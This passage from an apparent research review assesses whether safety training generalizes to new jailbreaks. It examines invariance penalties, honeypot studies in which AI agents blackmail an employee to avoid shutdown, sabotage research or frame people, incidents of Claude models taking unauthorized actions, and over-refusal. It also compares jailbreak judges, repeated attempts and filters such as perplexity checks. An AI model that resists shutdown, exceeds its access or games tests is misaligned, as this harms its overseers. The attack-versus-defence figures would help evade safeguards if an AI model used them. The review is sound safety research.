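The penalty may also have been too small for this explanation to hold. Rewards in this study range from −2 to 3.75, so the gap between two wordings can't exceed 5.75, and making the model do worse on the better one can improve the training objective only if λ is above about 0.17. Wang and colleagues used a λ of 0.0008 for AIR and don't report one for V-REx. If they used the same value for both, it was more than 200 times too small to cause the failure their theorem describes. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards before using them, but it shows why the missing λ for V-REx matters.

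V-REx may also have been tuned less carefully than AIR. A search that included values of λ close to zero and chose among them on familiar prompts should have found a version that did about as well as plain GRPO, as the searches in DomainBed usually did. The 36-point fall on familiar prompts suggests that nobody ran such a search. The result shows that V-REx can do harm at some strength, but a different strength might still help.

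The V-REx scores on familiar prompts are also odd because none of the six corresponds to a whole number of groups, while every other group score in the results does (the 71.15% above, for example, is 74 out of 104). A different test set or an average over several runs could explain this, but Wang and colleagues mention neither. The V-REx scores on unfamiliar prompts do fit whole numbers, and the harm on safety for those prompts is small. The percentages imply 102 groups, of which the GRPO model got 14 right without V-REx and 9 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

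Evidence from another field is mixed. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model on reasoning problems with the same logical structure, drawn from mathematics, medicine, law or science. A larger model wrote the solutions in all four domains, so the supervision was about equally reliable across them. V-REx beat ordinary training by an average of 3.5 points over four out-of-distribution tests, with three seeds, as Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict. But Cheng and colleagues report two different scores for ordinary training on the same data on one of the tests, 65.1% and 75.1%. V-REx scored 69.8% on that test, so whether it helped there depends on which baseline is right.

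### Whether the gain from AIR is real

The choice of λ for AIR may have involved the test data. Wang and colleagues report accuracy on both familiar and out-of-distribution prompts for a range of λ values, identify 0.0008 to 0.001 as the best range, and use 0.0008. They don't say whether they chose this value before seeing the out-of-distribution scores. They could have chosen it using only the separate validation set they used to monitor training.

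Even if they did use the test scores to choose settings, this can't account for most of the improvement on safety. Scores would have to vary by about 25 points from one setting to the next for the best of 20 equally good settings to look 47 points better than it is. The limited number of test groups can't explain the improvement either, because the standard error of the difference is about six points.

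Variation between training runs is harder to assess because Wang and colleagues give only one score for each method, without error bars or the number of seeds. The similar gains under GRPO and GSPO partly substitute for repeated runs, since they come from two separately trained pairs of models. A lucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the whole safety gain, but smaller differences, such as the 3.5-point loss in mathematics under GSPO, could easily be noise.

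A more puzzling question is how such a weak penalty could have such a large effect. In AIR's formula, the pressure to improve the free wording is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2}+2\lambda\,(R_o-R_a)$$

With λ at 0.0008 and the largest possible gap, the second term adds less than 2% to the first. The training code may scale the two terms differently, for example by summing the penalty over all the tokens in an answer but averaging the main objective. The penalty's effective strength would then depend on details that the formula leaves out, and another team might need a very different λ to get the same result.

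The formula also suggests a simple baseline that the study omits. AIR gives extra weight to free wordings on which the model lags behind. A developer could instead give all free wordings a constant extra weight, with no anchor, and tune that weight as carefully as λ. If this worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from more training on difficult prompts rather than from comparing them with an anchor.

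### How new the held-out prompts are

Using a different model and procedure to create the test prompts tests generalization better than randomly splitting a single set of prompts. The baseline's safety group score fell from 71.15% on familiar prompts to 13.73% on the new ones, so the two sets clearly differ in some way that affects the score. But Wang and colleagues don't describe leaving a whole attack family out of training, so the test mainly covers new wordings and templates.

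Wang and colleagues also don't say whether harmful requests used in training could reappear in the out-of-distribution test with different wording. When Cheng and colleagues allowed different versions of their problems to appear in both training and test, their method's accuracy rose by about 10 points. Such overlap would help every method in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but it might help AIR most, since AIR is designed to make the model treat different versions of a request alike.

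The safety tests don't measure over-refusal. Since all the safety groups come from harmful requests, a model could score well by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak. The AIR models didn't refuse everything, since they still solved most of the mathematics problems. The reward was also higher for refusals that offered a lawful alternative. Neither fact shows how the models would treat a harmless question about a dangerous subject, or a harmless request in a jailbreak template. Irpan and colleagues' consistency training made Gemini more likely to refuse harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, and AIR could do the same.

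The study is good evidence that an anchor can make one 14-billion-parameter model's refusals much more consistent across new wordings of harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about why V-REx failed, and it doesn't show whether AIR helps against a new attack family. Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the study with λ chosen for both penalties without the test prompts, several models trained with each method, and one jailbreak family held out entirely. They would also need harmless prompts in the same templates to measure over-refusal.

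## Safety training close to the test and far from it

Wang and colleagues tested AIR on new prompts of the same general kind as the training prompts. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained copies of one model either on scenarios that closely resembled the test or on conversations that differed from it much more than Wang's training prompts did. Training on the conversations worked as well as training on the scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

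The test measured misconduct in fictional dilemmas, not resistance to jailbreaks. Its scenarios are fixed and only tempt the model to misbehave, whereas attackers adapt to the model they face. The study is still relevant to novel attacks because it compares, on the same test, training data close to it with training data far from it, then checks the models on a broader test, a combination that is rare in studies of refusal training.

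### The dilemmas

In one scenario, the model is an AI agent with access to a company's email. It learns that an employee is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Scenarios like these are called honeypots. The misconduct rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the unethical option, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

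Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the main experiments, misbehaved in 22% of runs. Its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so acting as an agent was a new domain for it. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where many stories about AI end badly. Misconduct in the sabotage scenario also rose when they gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name apparently helped trigger good behaviour, much as a familiar template can trigger a refusal.

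Anthropic had pretrained the models before it published the scenarios, so the test itself can't have leaked into pretraining.

### Test-like scenarios and advice to users

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most direct remedy. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test.

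They then generated new responses with an instruction added to the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses explained why the unethical option was wrong, while the earlier ones had often ignored it.

In this comparison, the training data furthest from the test consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gives a careful answer. The dilemma is always the user's, and the model takes no action itself.

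| Training data | Amount of text | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The quality of the answers seems to have mattered more than the data's distance from the test. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. Both the unrewritten advice and the better test-like responses came from a model with a special instruction in its system prompt, but the test-like responses brought misconduct down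 to 3%. The test-like set was about ten times larger, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no reason to think that distance from the test is an advantage in itself.

The missing experiment would train a model on test-like scenarios with answers rewritten in the same way. If 3 million tokens of these also reduced misconduct to 1%, the advice data would be no more efficient. It could still generalize more broadly, which the honeypots can't measure.

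Kutasov and colleagues also used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour than the honeypots. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misconduct on this assessment, though it had nearly eliminated it on the honeypots.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

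### How training near the test weakens the test

A developer tests a model on a small set of scenarios to learn how it would behave in a much larger set that nobody can list. This works only while behaviour on the test is correlated with behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies of the test can break that correlation, so that the developer loses a way of detecting misalignment without having removed much of it.

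Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in 22% of test scenarios and a sound one in 1%. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of ten clean results in a row is

$$0.78^{10}\approx 0.08\ \text{(faulty)}\qquad 0.99^{10}\approx 0.90\ \text{(sound)}$$

A clean record is therefore about 11 times as likely from the sound model as from the faulty one, so it is quite good evidence that a model is sound. Now suppose the developer trains the faulty model on similar scenarios until it misbehaves in only 1% of them, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Both models now have a 90% chance of a clean record. A developer who was unsure before the test should be just as unsure after a clean record, but might well feel more confident.

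Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak. Direct training is sensible there because stopping that jailbreak is worthwhile in itself, whereas blackmail in a fictional office matters mostly as a symptom of a broader problem. But developers also treat jailbreaks as symptoms when they infer from a falling attack success rate that a model has become more robust in general. They can't use the same attacks both to train the model and to measure its general robustness, so they need to measure it on attack families held out of training.

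Training close to a test can still produce improvements that extend beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten failures, including compliance with jailbreaks, and repeatedly adjusted the methods to raise scores on several public benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark and in audits with longer conversations, and they worked on larger models. Optimising for several benchmarks probably makes a fix that works on only one kind of scenario less likely. The held-out benchmark makes the result credible, because the agents' scores on the others would be high whether or not the methods generalised.

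### Documents, stories and tools that nobody needed

Kutasov and colleagues also tried data still further from the honeypots. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large, well-made set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This left far more misconduct than the advice data did, although the starting models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

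Another experiment is closer to refusal training. Most of the original training tasks were harmful requests or jailbreak attempts, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues left the users' messages unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Misconduct on the honeypots then fell faster during training. They describe the reduction as substantial in their introduction, but as "small but significant" in the detailed results. Liu's prompt-injection detectors had trouble recognising familiar attacks in unfamiliar surroundings, so varying the surroundings is an easy precaution even if the gain is modest.

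### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI tested the idea on a much wider range of evaluations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes 15 desirable traits for a model, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model generated realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, and these determined the reward.

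These conversations made up only 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's usual mixture for reinforcement learning. The baseline was well matched, since it started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, all on the usual mixture.

On new conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety, health and other areas. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

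Three additional training runs help to explain the gain.

| Training run | Result |
|---|---|
| Trait conversations about health only | Better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average |
| Trait conversations with health and science removed | Still better on health and mental-health evaluations |
| All the trait conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations |

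The helpfulness run is the most useful control. It used the same conversations as the main run, so training on difficult situations alone can't explain the gain. The health-only run is the closest to a leave-one-domain-out test. Health conversations have little in common with programming tasks, yet the model avoided cheating on 40.0% of impossible coding tasks, up from 13.6%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues themselves question how far the evaluations are out of distribution. Tests of deception and of cheating at programming look different, but both may depend on honesty, which the training rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues regard this as part of their hypothesis, because a small number of traits that govern many behaviours would make broad generalization possible. But in their data on 13 OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was only 0.107, which is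 more than chance would produce but far too low to treat alignment as a single trait.

The gain was also smaller on more realistic prompts. The average improvement was 3.6 points on the 16 of 53 evaluations that used real usage data from OpenAI's products, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The trained model may have recognised some of the artificial tests, or real prompts may leave less room for improvement.

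### Resistance to harmful prompts

Jagadeesh and colleagues then instructed the model, before each conversation, to adopt a persona. One harmful persona gave misleading medical guidance, and another gave prohibited answers about mental health. These instructions are the part of the study closest to jailbreaks. The table gives the average score on five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better.

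| Prompt | Baseline | Trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental-health persona | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

Under the harmful medical persona, the trained model kept about 74% of its normal score, while the baseline kept about 36%. Both models improved by a similar amount under the helpful persona, so the training had not simply taught the model to ignore personas.

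This is encouraging, but two fixed harmful prompts are a small sample of what attackers could try. Health was one of the training domains, and some of the training conversations contained adversarial framing. The same test on the model trained without health conversations would have been more informative about unfamiliar attacks.

Training also raised the model's refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, which may be appropriate when the requests are harmful, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't account for the whole benefit. But they didn't measure refusals of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, which Gemini refused more often after consistency training.

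Another experiment used a weaker baseline, a model that had undergone no reinforcement learning. After both models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 and the baseline's fell by 0.36. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning of any kind might have produced this difference.

### Teaching the rules before the examples

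Examples of good behaviour can fit more than one rule, just as the labels on Colored MNIST fit both colour and shape. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to get the model to learn the intended rule by explaining it in advance. After pretraining, they trained the model on synthetic documents about its model spec, a document that sets out how the developer wants it to behave, and then fine-tuned it on examples in the usual way.

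They first tested this with preferences about cheese. Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were fine-tuned on the same statements of preference, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning examples were the same, so the documents must have determined how the models generalized from them.

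Li and colleagues ran a more serious test using honeypots in which an email agent discovers that the company may replace it. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations in which the model answered a single message. The main baseline added written reasoning to the same kind of conversations, based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment method.

| Model | Misconduct before | Deliberative alignment baseline | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
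|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Li and colleagues averaged these results over four training seeds, so a single lucky run can't explain them. But midtraining's advantage on Qwen3 depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. When they used as many as 80,000 examples, the baseline caught up and both methods came close to zero misconduct. This larger test used only one seed and left little misconduct to measure, so it can't show which method is better at that scale. It does suggest that midtraining helps partly by reducing the number of fine-tuning examples a developer needs.

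The training was also closer to the test than it looks from the format. Li and colleagues wrote the spec to address self-preservation, including why fear of replacement can distort judgement, and then tested whether the model would misbehave to avoid being replaced. Moving from reading and conversation to action is a real change of domain, but the developers knew which temptation to prepare the model for. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be a document explaining why a particular kind of manipulation should not work, and nobody can write one about a technique that hasn't been invented.

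They also compared ways of writing the spec. Adding either reasons or more detailed rules to a short list of rules reduced misconduct. Reasons were better than detailed rules at preventing one failure, in which the model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with the short list alone to 12% with detailed rules and 2% with reasons.

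### Who chose the tests

Together, these studies are the strongest evidence against the pessimistic view that safety training helps only in situations like those it covers. The gains are many times larger than those in DomainBed, they come from two companies, and some of the training data looked nothing like the test. The results are also compatible with DomainBed's finding about specialised methods, because none of the studies used a penalty on differences between domains. The models learned through ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on better data. Similarly, in image recognition, a better pretrained network and more varied pictures helped more than a new penalty.

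The tests were less independent of the training than the word "held-out" implies. Anthropic created the honeypots, the constitution and the automated assessment, and Kutasov also helped supervise the midtraining study, which used the same family of honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of their datasets was one of the most important parts of the work. They judged those versions by their honeypot scores, which is oracle selection in DomainBed's terms. They also began generating the advice data by summarizing the problem for the model that wrote it, saying they were worried about an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests.

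Selection alone can't explain the largest effects. The 3% misconduct rate came from the best of eight added instructions. By the formula used for Colored MNIST, choosing the best of eight equally good versions exaggerates the result by about 1.4 standard deviations. For selection to produce the whole fall from 15% to 3%, the standard deviation across versions would have to be more than eight points. But the differences between 1%, 2% and 3% could easily be noise.

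OpenAI's set of tests is broader and includes many benchmarks that outsiders built. But OpenAI's researchers chose which to include, and several measure closely related things. Three, for example, are versions of one test for cheating at programming. The error bars cover variation between test questions, not between training runs, although the health-only run and the run without health partly make up for this. Jagadeesh and colleagues write on OpenAI's blog that the company had already noticed that models with a lot of health data did well on alignment tests, and that this surprising transfer partly inspired the study. The evaluations were therefore not a completely fresh test of the hypothesis.

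### Failures outside the chosen tests

Unplanned situations are a harsher test because no researcher selected them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards for these evaluations. It attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

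By May, Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 presumably had this kind of training too. The incidents show that a model can behave almost perfectly on the honeypots and still commit serious misconduct elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues had said was possible. They don't show that the training failed to help, since nobody knows how often a model without it would have done the same.

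Lindsey (2026) gave a more general warning from inside Anthropic in December, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post explains the team's priorities and isn't an experiment, so it gives no rate to compare with the 1% on the honeypots. Lindsey's team studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models and investigates cases of misbehaviour, so it will also see more failures than a typical user would.

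But the judgement deserves weight, because Lindsey can see unpublished training attempts, while published studies tend to feature the methods that worked. It also fits the less successful results in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in near copies of the test removed only a third of the misconduct, and training on advice without the final rewriting removed even less. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Opus 4.5, which had the improved training, answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself.

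## Judges, attempts and sample sizes in comparisons of jailbreak defences

Attack success rates from different papers can rarely be used to compare defences. Besides the defence itself, a success rate depends on the judge, the number of attempts per request, the set of requests, the system prompt and how much over-refusal the developers accepted.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which an optimised-string attack succeeded on 31% of requests and a rival attack on 89%. The comparison used one answer per request for the optimised strings, but for the rival it generated 392 and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap doesn't show that the rival was better.

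Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 plain requests, using no jailbreak and a very random sampling setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one attempt each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% figures are only roughly comparable.

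Another problem is that some of those 160 requests are harmless. One is about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues considered one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A defence that refused all ten would get a better attack success rate, partly through over-refusal.

Standing instructions can affect success rates as much as the attack does. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) added a fixed safety reminder to every prompt. This cut the success rate of one optimised-string attack from 94% to 3% on GPT-3.5, but only from 93% to 59% on Vicuna, an older open model.

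### Disagreement between judges

Judges disagree partly because researchers define success differently. Some count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and others require a harmful answer or a breach of a company's policy. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the model understood the request and answered it completely. They sent 60 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini through 11 jailbreak methods, discarded the refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. Only 73 of the 330 (22%) met their criterion.

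They then ran existing judges on the same answers. A judge's recall is the share of real successes that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged answers that are real successes. Together they determine the attack success rate that the judge would report:

$$\text{reported rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures. All numbers are percentages.

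| Judge | Recall | Precision | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 0 | none flagged | 0 |
| StrongREJECT | 25.7 | 69.2 | 8 |
| JailMeter | 94.5 | 93.2 | 22 |
| HarmBench classifier | 84.9 | 53.5 | 35 |
| Judge from the past-tense study | 75.3 | 39.9 | 42 |
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6 | 23.6 | 92 |

The same 330 answers could therefore produce a headline figure anywhere from 0% to 92%, depending on the judge. Real evaluations also include many plain refusals, on which judges mostly agree, so the figures usually differ less. JailMeter's score makes it look better than it is, because its designers also wrote the criterion for the human labels.

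In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) repeated the test with six judges, using the same 330 answers and another 400 from four models under five attacks, this time with refusals included. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the 400 answers and 95.2% of the 330. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the 330.

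By the formula above, JADES would have reported a success rate of 23% on the 330 answers and JailbreakBench 26%, both close to the true 22%. JailbreakBench made three times as many mistakes as JADES, but its false alarms and misses largely cancelled out, which might not happen on another model or attack.

The language model behind a judge can matter more than the judge's design. StrongREJECT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 37.5% on the 330 answers when Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini, and 85.0% when Mu ran it with a newer open model. A paper that reports only "judged by StrongREJECT" omits the underlying model, which readers need to know to interpret the results.

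Mu did not score any competing defences, so the study can't show whether a different judge would change their ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues show with simple arithmetic how that could happen. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one model, and 90% and 30% on the other. With the same error rates and a true rate of only 10%, the judge would report 22% and 36%. False alarms matter most when few attacks succeed, which is the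 situation of any good defence.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four common judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them little better than chance on average. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the easy refusals. People rated 1,437 of these flagged answers, or 22%, as harmful. The study also did not test defences, which can change the style of a model's answers and so a judge's error rates.

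### Repeated attempts

Suppose a defended model gives a harmful answer to a request 4% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 is

$$1-0.96^{20}\approx 0.56$$

For the same model, a developer who tests each request once would report 4%, and one who tests each request 20 times would report 56%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Luo and Han repeatedly sent the same 100 plain harmful requests to several models. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once and, for Llama 3.1 8B, the percentage expected if attempts were independent.

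| Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna | Llama 3.1 8B if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 5 | 7 | 33 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 16 | 58 | 31 |
| 15 | 7 | 22 | 83 | 67 |
| 36 | 8 | 26 | 94 | 93 |
| 80 | 11 | 27 | 98 | over 99 |

Llama often answers a few of the requests but refuses the rest nearly every time, so extra attempts soon stop helping. Vicuna eventually answers almost every request. No fixed formula can therefore convert a single-attempt success rate into a rate for 20 attempts. Researchers have to measure the 20-attempt rate, or at least publish the results for each request.

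Testing with too few attempts can also hide how weak a defence is. When Luo and Han tried each of a disguise attack's three variants once on Vicuna, an output filter lowered the attack's success rate from 52% to 35%. With 36 attempts per request, the filter lowered it only from 100% to 97%.

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) took between one and five answers per prompt from four small models. They found that a single answer underestimates vulnerability and that most of the increase comes by about the third answer, so they recommend three as a practical number. The evidence for stopping at three is weak. They judged the answers with simple rules, and with three answers per prompt Gemma had only four successes, a rate of about 2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, Luo and Han's figures kept rising well beyond five attempts. An attacker has no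 reason to stop at three answers, though three may be enough for a routine check.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, a model that refuses every time will still appear to fail on 18% of requests after 20 independent attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in one comparison, where an attack based on heavy resampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the rates were multiplied by the judge's precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

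### Sampling error

Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of requests against one defence and 15% against another, and each test used its own sample of 100 requests. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{100}+\frac{0.15\times0.85}{100}}\approx 0.047$$

The five-point gap is therefore about one standard error. Two equally good defences would differ by at least that much in more than a quarter of such tests. Researchers would need about 680 requests per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

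Testing both defences on the same requests helps, because hard and easy requests affect both equally. In the best case, the ten requests that succeed against one defence are all among the fifteen that succeed against the other, so the defences differ on five requests. Even then, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the 5% threshold.

More attempts per request don't make up for having too few requests. Sending 100 requests 50 times each measures the model's behaviour on those 100 very precisely, but adds little information about requests outside that set. Even if no attack succeeds on any of the 100 requests, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

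### CASCADE

Of the studies comparing jailbreak defences, Luo and Han's CASCADE comes closest to DomainBed's equal conditions. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences. Every attacker can change only the user's prompt, gets no access to the model's internals and has to succeed in a single message. Attacks of the same kind get the same number of queries, from 5 to 80 depending on the kind. The main tests all use the same 100 harmful requests and the same judge, the HarmBench classifier.

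The defences work at three points. Input guards screen the prompt, input modifications add to or change it, and output guards screen the exchange once the model has answered. At each point, Luo and Han kept the four defences that did least harm to ordinary answers, then tested them against five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, in per cent, for four of the five attacks.

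| Defence | Optimised strings | Instructions about answer style | Disguised requests | Requests rewritten by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 94 | 100 | 91 |
| Perplexity filter (blocks unnatural text) | 1 | 94 | 100 | 94 |
| Prompt Guard 2 on the prompt | 60 | 0 | 57 | 94 |
| WildGuard on the prompt | 3 | 2 | 23 | 60 |
| Llama Guard 3 on the answer | 13 | 4 | 97 | 39 |
| Safety reminder | 59 | 82 | 96 | 92 |
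| Best-balanced three-stage combination | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The perplexity filter blocks almost all optimised strings but is useless against other attacks. It would have ranked near the top in a test made up mostly of optimised strings, like the one for AttentionSwitch. Prompt Guard is also uneven, blocking all attacks of one kind and none of another.

Guards based on language models kept most of their advantage under equal conditions. Averaged over both models and all five attacks, WildGuard reduced attack success by 80% on prompts and 71% on answers, and Llama Guard by 67%. Input modifications reduced it by only 2% to 18%. The two weakest append a ready-made optimised string to the user's prompt, and one of them also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 16%. Luo and Han used the inventors' strings without tuning them for the new models, so the test may be unfair to these two defences.

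Combining defences worked best. The combination in the last row of the table, which has two input guards, the safety reminder and three output guards, reduced attack success by 97.4%. Luo and Han then tried it on two newer models with 200 mostly new requests, and it reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But the defended models refused about 8% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from none without the defences.

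A few successes can shift these averages considerably, because every attack gets equal weight, however rarely it worked without defences. A simpler combination reduced attack success on GPT-5.4-mini by 92.3%. Most of the remaining 7.7 points come from one request out of 200, the only success left for an attack that had previously succeeded four times, which counts as a reduction of only 75%. The ranking of the best combinations is also fragile, because the four with three stages let through between 18 and 32 of 1,000 test cases, each a different mix of request, attack and model, and Luo and Han did not repeat the runs.

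CASCADE also does not control for several things that matter for novel attacks. The final test used new models and requests but the same five attacks that had guided the choice of defences. Those attacks were already public, so the guards' training data may include them. Luo and Han chose the attacks because they succeeded against undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. They did not tune every defence equally or compare defences at the same level of over-refusal.

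The judge was also less reliable on undefended outputs. When Luo and Han checked its verdicts by hand, 82% were correct for undefended outputs and 90% for defended ones.

CASCADE leaves out every defence that changes the model's training, which is its largest gap for the question of refusal training. Luo and Han wanted defences that anyone could add without access to the model's weights. Their results therefore show which filters work when placed around a model, but not which kind of safety training generalizes.

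### Larger shared comparisons

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, has the most ambitious standard test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses standard prompts, common criteria and several judges at once, so that developers can compare systems and successive releases. The project scores each system with and without attacks and calls the difference the resilience gap:

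$$\text{gap}=\text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

NVR is the share of answers that don't violate the rules. The gap has to appear next to the two rates it comes from, because a system that falls from 99% to 89% has twice the gap of one that falls from 70% to 65% but is much safer under attack. Using several judges may help less than hoped, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

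The MLCommons benchmark compares finished systems that differ in pretraining, safety training and filters, so a good score can't show which of these produced it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) solves a different part of the problem by turning published attacks into programs that run under identical conditions, but it leaves adding defences to future work.

None of these projects compares several safety-training methods by applying them to the same pretrained model, tuning them equally and testing them on attack families absent from all of their training data.

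## What must stay the same across attacks for safety training to carry over

No training method can do well on every possible domain, because any classifier that does well on one domain would fail on another in which the same inputs had the opposite labels. Robey therefore calls generalization to arbitrary domains impossible unless something restricts how the domains can differ. Every claim of generalization assumes such a restriction, often without stating it. On Colored MNIST, for example, the claim assumes that a digit's shape predicts its label equally well however the colours vary.

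For jailbreaks, the natural candidate for what stays the same is the harm in the request. Putting a harmful request in a new template doesn't make it less harmful, and the model should still refuse it. But safety training can carry over on this basis only if the model still recognises the disguised harm and recognising it still leads to a refusal. Three studies of models' internal activations provide evidence on this, but their results seem to conflict.

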